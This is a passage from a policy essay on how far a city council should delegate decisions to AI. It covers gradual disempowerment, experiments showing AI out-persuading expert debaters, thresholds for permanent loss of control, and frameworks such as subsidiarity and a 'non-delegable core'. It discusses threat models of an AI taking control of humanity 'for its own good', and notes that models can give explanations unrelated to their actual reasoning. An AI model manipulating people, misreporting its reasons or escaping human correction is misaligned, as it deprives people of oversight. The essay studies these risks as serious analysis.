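If the council later regrets automating all ten services, its former officials may have retired, leaving nobody to train new ones. The colleges, unions and tribunals that once supported or checked their work may have closed for lack of use. Laws may also have changed to suit the software. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could help write rules so complicated that people would need AI to understand them.

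Dependence makes reversal harder even where people still have the necessary skills. If switching off a system would stop benefit payments the same day, the council can hardly threaten to do it. The supplier knows this and can raise its prices or ignore complaints. *Policy myopia* treats disempowerment as irreversible once people have no way to contest decisions.

Krook compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a judge gives someone else the power to run an adult's affairs. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021. Krook imagines a highly capable AI putting the whole human race under a conservatorship for people's own good, and making better decisions than they would. People would then have to choose between submitting to it and living worse lives. Spears could appeal to a court that her conservators did not run, and a judge ended her conservatorship. People would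 have no comparable way out if their judges, lawyers and journalists all depended on the system they wanted to escape.

People would also have to want to escape AI management. A system that supplies their news and advice could influence whether they see anything wrong with it, and recent experiments suggest that AI can be very good at changing people's minds.

### Experiments on AI persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated the proposal again. Half of the conversations lasted more than 14 minutes. For comparison, other participants chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

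The human persuaders included members of the public, roughly the best tenth of 1,154 contestants in a persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and did an average of eight hours of paid research. They and the best tournament contestants could win prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with a neutral chat (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
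|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament contestants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have said in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. But when the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In the first experiment, debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write an average of 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 almost instantly. So its advantage seems to come largely from supplying more information faster. In another experiment,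 the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

These results make it plausible that a company could use AI to defend its system more persuasively than residents could argue against it. They don't show that AI systems would defend themselves without instructions, because the researchers told the systems to persuade people. The ratings came straight after the conversations, so they don't show how long the changes in people's views lasted. A neighbour talking face to face might also do better than a debater who has to type. Residents could use AI to make their own case, although Hackenburg and colleagues warn that such contests might then depend on who has access to the most powerful systems.

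### What would count as permanent disempowerment

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets two conditions for the permanent disempowerment of people who are still alive. Humanity must have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and must permanently lack any realistic way to regain it. Dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control is not enough. People can have meaningful influence without supervising everything, provided their institutions let them shape important goals, challenge decisions and change how they use AI.

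Sienicki and Sienicki use one quantity for people's present influence and another for their chance of avoiding a permanent loss. The first, *H*(*t*), runs from 0, for no meaningful influence at time *t*, to 1, for strong influence. The second, *Q*, is the probability that people keep or regain meaningful influence, given that some dangerous process *F* is under way. If *E* is the event of permanent loss, then

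*Q* = 1 − P(*E* | *F*).

There is no agreed way to measure *H*, and it doesn't specify how influence is divided among people, but the distinction between *H* and *Q* is useful even without numbers. On a smaller scale, the Dutch had very little say over their government under German occupation in 1940, so their *H* was low. They still had allies and a government in exile, and they recovered their independence in 1945. Another society might still vote on every important issue while its last experienced officials retired and its courts came to rely on software that no judge could question. Its *H* would be high, but its *Q* might be falling, and a survey asking people how much say they had would not detect the decline.

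A low *Q* is an estimate of risk and does not prove that a permanent loss has happened. Even thirty years without recovery would not prove it without an explanation of why people could not recover their influence later.

Permanently handing over all four of the city's decisions would not meet this definition, because national lawmakers could still intervene and people elsewhere would still govern themselves. Relative disempowerment would not meet it either while people had a realistic way to regain their influence. The evidence about oil states and persuasion makes parts of the mechanism more credible, but it falls far short of showing that humanity will reach this point.

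### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual loss of control treat people as onlookers. He says these scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that slows it, such as protest and political conflict. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Film and television writers in the United States went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on how studios could use it.

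People also respond to what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Jedlička thinks a prediction that AI will take control could instead prompt people to prevent that outcome. He calls a large upheaval of this kind a "social singularity", after the "technological singularity", a sudden leap in technology after which AI transforms society. The social singularity could happen first and prevent the technological one.

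This is a serious gap in Kulveit and colleagues' account, though they discuss resistance. They expect workers to lose bargaining power when employers have AI alternatives, and governments to use AI to predict and stop unrest. The writers' strike fits this, because it hurt the studios only while they needed writers. The Luddites' revolt had little lasting direct effect. Resistance is therefore more likely to succeed while institutions still need the people who resist, and institutions currently need a great many people.

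Jedlička also expects countries to follow different paths. For example, the European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government keeps tighter control of its economy. Kulveit and colleagues reply that countries which limit AI may fall behind, leaving the strongest economies in the countries where people have the least influence. That is possible, but competition does not always eliminate such differences. Several European countries have stayed rich with long holidays and strict employment laws. But full automation might give their rivals a much larger advantage than longer working hours do.

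Jedlička does not claim that resistance will succeed. He accepts that events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. He also thinks people could lose control permanently even if they lived peacefully with AI.

### Owners, voters and regulators

A different objection is that people would still own the machines, elect governments and write regulations. Someone without a job could live off investments that an AI system managed, as pensioners now live off funds that professionals manage. People have also long depended on markets and bureaucracies that none of them controls, as Asimov's Susan Calvin pointed out.

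Defenders of the argument can reply that those markets and bureaucracies needed people to run them, and that formal control does not guarantee real control. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but he doesn't set the rates. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landowners who began the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Investments also depend on a state that enforces property rights. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely off investments can't replace them if there are no jobs.

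These historical examples only partly support the argument. English kings lost much of their power in open conflict. Parliament had Charles I executed in 1649 and replaced James II forty years later. If owners and voters lost control that way, they would at least notice. The landowners are a better example of gradual loss, but they lost power to other people, who could later lose it to voters.

The reply is most convincing when the people in charge cannot judge what they approve, like the Dutch officials who reviewed risk scores without knowing the reasons for them.

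### Systems that would act for people

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. People can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so an aligned AI system (one that reliably pursues what the people it serves want) might help them get more of what they want. Refusing to hand over control could then be a grave mistake. Such a system might also protect people who have nothing to bargain with, as good parents protect a baby.

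Krook objects even to a system that acts in people's interests, because he believes no reward can make up for the loss of autonomy. This is too strong as a general rule. A passenger who lets a driverless car choose the route has given up very little and may avoid a serious injury. His objection is more persuasive when the car won't take her to her best friend's birthday party because the roads are wet, and she has no other way to get there.

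It also matters whom an aligned system serves. A tax office's software might faithfully pursue the office's goals without regard for taxpayers' interests, and software that obeyed a president personally could help him escape everyone else's control. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that would represent ordinary people. A benefit claimant with a loyal delegate could negotiate much better than she could alone. But if the benefits office no longer needed her vote or anything else from her, it would have little reason to listen to her or her delegate.

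Modern democracies support many people who cannot work, which shows that care does not always depend on usefulness. Those people can usually vote, and they have relatives, as well as fellow citizens who expect to grow old themselves. If nobody's work were needed, a society would have to maintain that support without the workers who now pay for it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also asks whether people could deal with these problems as they appeared. A sudden takeover might become visible only when it was too late to stop, but people could deal with gradual problems if they noticed them in time and still had the means to act. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, how many major corporate decisions it makes and how complicated laws have become. They also suggest taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect such limits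 to be mostly stopgaps, because companies and countries would gain by evading them. They say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

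## Weighing autonomy against better results when deciding what to delegate

A council can choose which of its own decisions to delegate to AI, even though it cannot stop companies and governments from competing to automate. To choose, it has to compare what residents gain from better decisions with what they lose by no longer making those decisions themselves. Philosophers disagree about how to make this comparison, and some doubt that it is possible.

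### Four ways to count autonomy

Suppose a district of 10,000 people has an assembly that decides which of its streets stay open to through traffic. The city offers to let its traffic system decide instead. In one version, the system would save 50,000 commuters 20 seconds a day each. In another, it would cut serious injuries on the district's streets from six a year to one. A survey finds that the average resident would pay £30 a year to keep the decision local, or £300,000 a year across the district.

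The simplest approach treats autonomy as one good among others and gives it a weight. Over 220 working days the commuters would save about 61,000 hours, worth £610,000 at £10 an hour. That is more than the £300,000 given to the district's autonomy, at £30 for each resident, so the district loses its say. The same happens in the other version if the council values avoiding a serious injury at £200,000, because preventing five is worth £1 million. Most people could accept the result about injuries, but the result about commuters is much less plausible, because hardly any commuters would notice saving 20 seconds, while 10,000 people would lose control of their own streets. Under this approach, small gains to enough people can outweigh almost any loss to a few. A defender could raise the weight to £70 a resident, which reverses the answer for the commuters, but a survey is a poor way to choose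 between £30 and £70. People also answer such surveys partly according to what they can afford, so a poor district would seem to care less about its streets than a rich one.

A second approach treats autonomy as a constraint that nobody may trade for other benefits. The district then keeps control of its streets however much commuters would gain, even if the system would spare five people a year from serious injury. That is hard to defend to the people who get hurt, especially if they live elsewhere and have no vote in the assembly. Constraints can also conflict, since closing a street in one district may fill the next district's streets with cars. Sen also showed, in what is now called Sen's paradox, that people who each control their own affairs can end up with a result that all of them like less than another available one.

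Some philosophers give autonomy priority only once people have enough of other things. John Rawls gave basic liberties this kind of priority over economic gains once a society had reached reasonably favourable conditions. Suppose the council sets the threshold at two serious injuries a year, and districts at or below it keep control of their streets. This rule gives sensible answers if the district has two injuries a year in the version about commuters and six in the other. But a district with two injuries a year would keep control even if the system would prevent both, while a district with three would lose control even if the system would prevent only one. The council would then be using the system in the district where it prevents fewer injuries, and the difference of one injury between the districts may be chance.

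On the last approach, the council cannot compare autonomy with better results until residents have decided what they want, because they need autonomy to work out what "better" means. Residents may not know whether they would rather have quick journeys or a street where children can play until they have argued about it with their neighbours. By using £10 an hour, the council assumes an answer to that argument. This is a good reason not to let a system choose the district's aims. But people can know without any discussion that fewer injuries are better, other things being equal. The approach also gives residents little reason to keep control after they have voted on their aims, because they could let the system do the rest.

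| How autonomy counts | Commuters save 20 seconds a day | Injuries fall from six a year to one |
|---|---|---|
| As a good with a weight of £30 a resident | The system decides | The system decides |
| As a constraint | The district decides | The district decides |
| As a priority once injuries are at or below two a year | The district decides, if it has two injuries or fewer | The system decides |
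| As a precondition for knowing what is better | Residents must first settle their aims | Residents must first settle their aims |

Weighing, constraints and thresholds suit different decisions. Weighing makes sense when people share an aim and are choosing the means to it, such as how long a traffic light should stay green. When people disagree about the aim, they have no agreed measure to weigh with and have to settle the matter among themselves. A constraint is most plausible for personal decisions, such as whom to marry. A threshold can be useful as a warning, as long as it does not settle the matter automatically. For example, a district with many injuries could be required to justify its street plan.

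### Subsidiarity

Subsidiarity is the principle that a higher level should decide only what a lower level cannot adequately decide. Its classic statement in Catholic social teaching is in *Quadragesimo Anno* (Pius XI, 1931). Pius thought that individualism had destroyed most of the associations that once stood between individuals and the state, leaving the state with more tasks than it could handle. He accepted that, because conditions had changed, only large associations could now do many things that small ones used to do. But he called it an injustice to give a higher association what a lower one can do for itself. He also argued that a state governs more effectively if it leaves lesser matters to others and concentrates on what it alone can do.

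Subsidiarity takes its name from the Latin *subsidium*, meaning help. According to Pius, larger bodies should help the members of society and "never destroy and absorb them". *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Scherz and Green, 2025), a book by a research group that the Vatican convened, treats the principle partly as a defence against totalitarian states equipped with new technology. The Vatican has since published an encyclical on AI, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), which Leo signed on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical on labour that Pius's letter had commemorated.

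The European Union made subsidiarity a legal rule. Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union applies to matters that both the Union and its member states may regulate. On these matters, the Union may act only if member states cannot sufficiently achieve the action's aim nationally, regionally or locally, and the Union can achieve it better because of the action's scale or effects. If national parliaments holding a third of the votes object to a draft law on these grounds, its proposer must normally review it, but may then keep it with an explanation.

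Subsidiarity lets a higher level take over a task only when lower levels fall short, and this condition matters most when the higher level is always more competent. Suppose towns must fill potholes within seven days. One town takes five, and a national AI system would take two. The town keeps the job because it already meets the standard. Oates's theorem supports local decisions only while the centre cannot tailor its services to each place, but subsidiarity can keep a decision local even when the centre knows everything, provided the town does the job well enough.

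This protection depends on who decides what counts as enough. Once some towns use the system and repair potholes in two days, residents elsewhere may come to see five days as a failure. If "sufficiently" came to mean "as well as the system", a town could keep only the tasks it did at least as well as the system, and it would lose them all if the system was better at every one. The higher level can also take tasks from towns by choosing an aim that no town can meet alone. For example, no town can achieve "the same repair time everywhere in the country" by itself, however quickly it fills its own potholes. The standard should therefore describe what residents need, such as roads where potholes don't cause cyclists to fall, and residents should have a say in setting it.

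Kammer (2013), in *Catholic Social Thought (CST) and Subsidiarity*, gives a reason for a town to accept five days when it could have two, and the reason does not depend on competence. He bases subsidiarity on human dignity, because he thinks people are most truly human when they make decisions and solve problems close to those affected. On this account, residents lose something when a better system takes over, even though their roads improve. This seems much more convincing for a school or a village green than for potholes, which few people find fulfilling to manage.

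In many such cases, it may be better for the national system to help the town by telling it which roads are about to crack, and leave the town to plan its repairs. The town would get much of the benefit and still decide. But subsidiarity concerns levels of human organisation, and it sets no limit on how much a town may hand to a machine of its own. A council could therefore satisfy Article 5(3) while letting software run everything it does.

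### What it is worth to be able to change one's mind

A council that expects an AI system to do well may still be wrong about the system's aims. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the aims are sound, in which case the council gains 100 by delegating. If they are not, it loses 20 if it can revoke the delegation and 1,500 if it cannot. If it keeps the present arrangement, it gains and loses nothing.

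If the council can revoke the delegation, its expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20, or 88. If it cannot, the expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,500, or −60. The council should therefore accept the revocable arrangement and refuse the permanent one, even though the system is equally likely to be sound in both. It could spend up to 88 on keeping the arrangement revocable, for example by employing people who could take the work back, and still do no worse than if it refused to delegate.

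These figures are invented, and the answer for permanent delegation changes quickly with the probability.

| Chance that the aims are sound | Revocable | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | −700 |
| 90% | 88 | −60 |
| 95% | 94 | 20 |
| 99% | 98.8 | 84 |

Permanent delegation breaks even at a probability of 93.75 percent, or at 90 percent if the possible loss is 900 instead of 1,500. Revocable delegation breaks even at about 17 percent, so the council can be very unsure of the probability and still know that it is worth trying. This matters because no trial can establish the 90 percent figure, which depends partly on what residents will care about in ten years.

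The loss of 20 assumes that the council will notice a problem and act in time. Suppose it does so with probability *d*, and otherwise loses 1,500 despite its legal right to cancel. With the original 90 percent, the expected value of delegation is 148*d* − 60, so the council needs a better than 41 percent chance of catching the problem. A council with a cancellation clause but no remaining staff might not have that good a chance. As earlier handovers make reversal harder, an arrangement worth 88 when the council signed it may become one it should have refused.

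Expected value also leaves out who bears the loss. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) argues that a decision which prevents people from challenging it later is not fully legitimate, because future residents will live under a system they had no part in choosing and cannot readily change. Taken strictly, this would also count against sewers and railways, which commit later generations. The argument is stronger when a decision removes the means of making other decisions, as when a council closes the only office that could run an alternative.

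But making a decision easy to revoke can be a disadvantage. If councillors could suspend a school admissions rule whenever an influential parent complained, the rule would protect nobody. The council could require a public vote and several months' notice before changing the rule, while still allowing it to be suspended immediately for serious faults.

### The Non-Delegable Core

Several writers have proposed limits on what public bodies may delegate to AI. The strictest is the Non-Delegable Core, which Engin and colleagues set out in July 2026, developing an idea two of them published the year before. It covers decisions that determine fundamental rights, exercise coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or require moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. For these, a person must be "constitutively present in the act of deciding". Supervising from a distance or reviewing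 the results afterwards is not enough.

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. Engin and colleagues deliberately make an argument that applies even to systems that might decide very well. They say a legitimate decision needs someone who can bear responsibility for it and whom others can punish, remove or overrule. They also think the problem gets worse as systems improve, because people become less able to second-guess them usefully and defer to them more. They cite Robodebt as an example, although that system performed badly.

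They answer three objections. The first is that humans remain in charge because people wrote the rules. They reply that these decisions arise in circumstances the rules did not anticipate. The second is that another AI system could check the first one. They think this does not help, because neither system can bear responsibility. The third, which they find strongest, is that algorithms can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect and contest. They accept this, but reply that it improves the decisions without making anyone answerable for them.

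That reply overlooks that a minister is responsible for thousands of decisions she never sees, which Engin and colleagues themselves describe as how accountability used to work. Parliament could also hold a minister responsible for decisions made by software she chose to use. They can answer that an official made each of the old decisions and could explain it when questioned. That difference matters, but it supports having someone who can investigate and correct a decision at least as much as having someone present when it is made. An investigator who is present but has only ninety seconds for each claim can do very little.

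The four criteria also cover a large number of decisions. A parking fine is coercive, and a child cannot repeat her first year at school. If every such decision needed a person, the council could automate very little, and Engin and colleagues accept that refusing to use a capable system can also fail the public. They leave the exact boundary in each field to later work. One way to narrow the requirement would be to involve a person only when a decision goes against someone. Software could approve a straightforward claim in seconds, but a person would have to decide before the office refused a claim or demanded money back. No claimant would then lose her income without a person deciding it, though the council would still have to check that the software was not approving false claims.

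The proposal has a second level, for harms that no single decision reveals. Removing one social media post rarely threatens anyone's basic rights, but millions of removals could narrow what a society can discuss. No person could be present for each removal, so Engin and colleagues require an institution that continuously monitors the pattern and has the power to correct it. This requirement is easier to put into practice than the rule about individual decisions, and it would catch some problems that case-by-case review would miss.

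### Lessons from administrative law

Legislatures have long delegated decisions to bodies that know more than they do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, compares AI systems with American administrative agencies, which have more expertise than Congress and the courts but may pursue aims Congress did not intend. He asks whether AI systems should help govern AI, but the comparison also applies to a council deciding what to delegate to them.

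Under American law, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and must be especially explicit when it delegates a question of great importance. An agency generally has to announce a proposed rule, invite comments and take account of them. Courts then check whether it considered the evidence and gave its true reasons rather than a justification it made up later. Judges can do this even when they can't tell whether the rule is the best one. In one of Caputo's examples, an AI system follows clear guidance to propose a threshold for when a company should run a full safety evaluation of a new model, and an accountable person accepts or rejects it.

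The requirement of a guiding principle would distinguish fairly well between decisions the city could delegate and those it couldn't, if courts applied it strictly. A traffic system can follow the instruction "reduce journey times without increasing casualties", but "spend the money where it does most good" gives a budget system almost no guidance. American courts, however, have accepted principles as loose as regulating in the public interest, so a council that copied the doctrine as judges apply it might end up delegating almost everything.

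Requiring reasons may also be a weaker check on AI than on officials. A judge can ask for an agency's internal records and catch an official who gave a false reason, but a language model can give a sensible explanation that has nothing to do with how it produced its output. Caputo hopes that techniques for examining what happens inside AI systems will eventually reveal more about their reasons than courts can learn about an agency's. Until someone can show this for the system in question, a council should test the system's explanation by changing the fact that supposedly mattered and checking whether the output changes.

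He presents his analysis as preliminary and admits that administrative law is in upheaval. In 2024, for example, the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear laws, so an agency no longer has the last word on how far its own powers extend. Similarly, a council should not let a system, or the company that supplies it, decide how far the system's powers extend.

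### Constitutional limits on who may delegate

A council may also lack the right to hand over a power that voters gave it. John Locke held that a legislature cannot transfer its power to make laws, because the people who delegated that power did not authorise the legislature to pass it on. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, cite Locke to argue that governments rule people when they use algorithms to allocate benefits or assess criminal risk, and need the people's authority to do so.

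Mei and Broyde build on early modern Protestant political thought, especially that of the jurist Johannes Althusius, who described a political community as a union of smaller communities that keep authority over their own affairs. Under their proposal, representative institutions would have to authorise a public AI system. Tribal governments, tenants' councils and other local bodies could accept or reject its use within their own domains. Individuals could refuse to submit to a system that intruded on their conscience, and would need to show only a credible threat of this, not actual harm. Unions would negotiate over AI at work. To support this, Mei and Broyde cite a 1964 case in which the Supreme Court found that a company should have bargained with its union before contracting out maintenance work.

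Unlike consultation, this gives communities the power to refuse. A tenants' council could reject software that sets its building's heating without much harm to anyone outside. The power works less well when refusal affects others. If one district rejects the traffic system and closes its streets, the traffic moves to neighbouring districts. Mei and Broyde also rely on *McCulloch v. Maryland*, the 1819 case in which the Supreme Court stopped a state from taxing a national bank. The case supports their claim that public power comes from the people, but it fits poorly with a local right to refuse because it protected a national institution from local interference.

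A right to refuse on grounds of conscience needs limits too. It could protect a parent who objects to a school system that predicts her child's religious beliefs, but it could hardly let a driver ignore traffic lights because she objects to the software that controls them.

Locke's rule is too strict if it forbids all delegation of rule-making, because modern governments could not work without delegating some of it. A more useful requirement is that a body may hand over only decisions it has the right to make. Engin and colleagues give the example of the National Health Service, which Scotland and Wales run for themselves, while the UK Parliament controls the rules on data protection and medical devices that apply to AI in their services. They argue that the authority for a system must come from the level of government with the democratic mandate for the service, even if another level built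 the system. By that standard, if the law made admissions the council's responsibility, a ministry with an excellent admissions system could offer it to the city but could not impose it.

### Deciding the four city cases

These proposals and the four ways of counting autonomy suggest six criteria for the council's decisions. It should ask whether residents agree on the ends, whether local choices affect others, and whether it could reverse the handover. It should also ask whether people could contest the results, how close the decision comes to a person's own life, and whether the city would still have people able to do the work.

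| | Traffic | Benefit claims | School places | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on ends | Fairly high | High, except on how to trade one error for another | Partial | Low |
| Spillovers | Large | Small | Large, because places are limited | Large within the city |
| Reversibility | Good, with old signal plans in reserve | Good for the council, poor for a claimant left without money | Good between years, poor for a child already placed | Poor once services close |
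| Contestability | Good for overall results, poor for one journey | Good if claimants get reasons | Good under a published rule | Poor |
| Closeness to a person's life | Low | High for anyone wrongly accused | High | High for people who depend on a service |
| Ability to take the task back | Needs engineers | Needs trained investigators | Easy with a simple rule | Hard once councillors stop budgeting |

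Each criterion should be used to answer a different question, because adding up scores would bring back the problem of choosing weights. If residents seriously disagree about the goals, their representatives should keep the decision. If they mostly agree, an AI system may decide, as long as the city can take the task back and somebody can contest the results. Large spillovers are a reason to decide for the whole city, though not necessarily by AI. The more personal a decision is, the more of it should stay with the person it affects or with another person who will listen to her.

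The council should let the system run traffic, because journeys affect one another across the city and nobody expresses their values through signal timing. Councillors should still vote on how much delay is worth accepting to prevent an injury, and should limit how much longer any area's journeys may become. Residents would keep control of parking on their own streets, but a citywide body would have to approve any closure to through traffic. The council should publish results every year, let the contract lapse unless it votes to renew it, and keep enough engineers to run the old signal plans. It could practise running them one Sunday a year. Without those engineers, it should not sign, because it would have the legal right to end the arrangement but no practical way to do so.

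The city should delegate less when checking benefit claims. The system can suggest which claims to look at, alongside a random sample that shows what it misses. Councillors should decide how many honest claimants they are willing to investigate to find one more overpayment. A person with enough time and information to disagree with the system should decide whether to open an investigation, and payments should continue until someone has heard the claimant and made a decision. Claimants should learn why the system flagged them and be able to appeal. An independent auditor should also check the flags as a whole, since they might fall mostly on one neighbourhood even if each is reasonable. This will catch less fraud than letting the system stop payments on its own, and it will cost more in staff. The extra cost is worth paying because the city can recover from an overpayment, but an honest claimant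 may be unable to recover from three months without money.

A council should let a computer assign school places by a published rule, but should not let a learning system decide which school would suit each child. Someone has to coordinate the places because giving one child a place can mean refusing another. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a method for this in 1962. Each child applies to the school her family ranks first. Schools provisionally keep the applicants with the highest priority and reject the rest, who then apply to their next choice. A school may drop a child if one with higher priority applies later, and the process ends when no rejected child has another school to apply to. If families can list as many schools as they like, none can do better by lying about its preferences. Councillors would decide the priorities, such as siblings, distance or a lottery, and parents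 would still visit schools and rank them. A person should hear appeals from families whose circumstances the rule did not foresee. A predictive system might match some children better, but parents could not easily plan around it or check it, and they would stop providing the information about their preferences that it needs.

The council should not delegate the budget, even if the system would make more progress on the council's stated goals for the same money. Residents disagree about those goals, and they form their views partly by arguing over actual choices, such as whether to keep a library or pay for more home care. The system can still estimate what each option would cost, find waste that nobody wants to defend, and draft several budgets that reflect different priorities. Councillors should then choose among them, or write another, and explain their choice to the people who lose by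 it. Some of their choices will be worse than the system's, but residents who think a choice was wrong can campaign against the councillors at the next election, and other residents can argue back.
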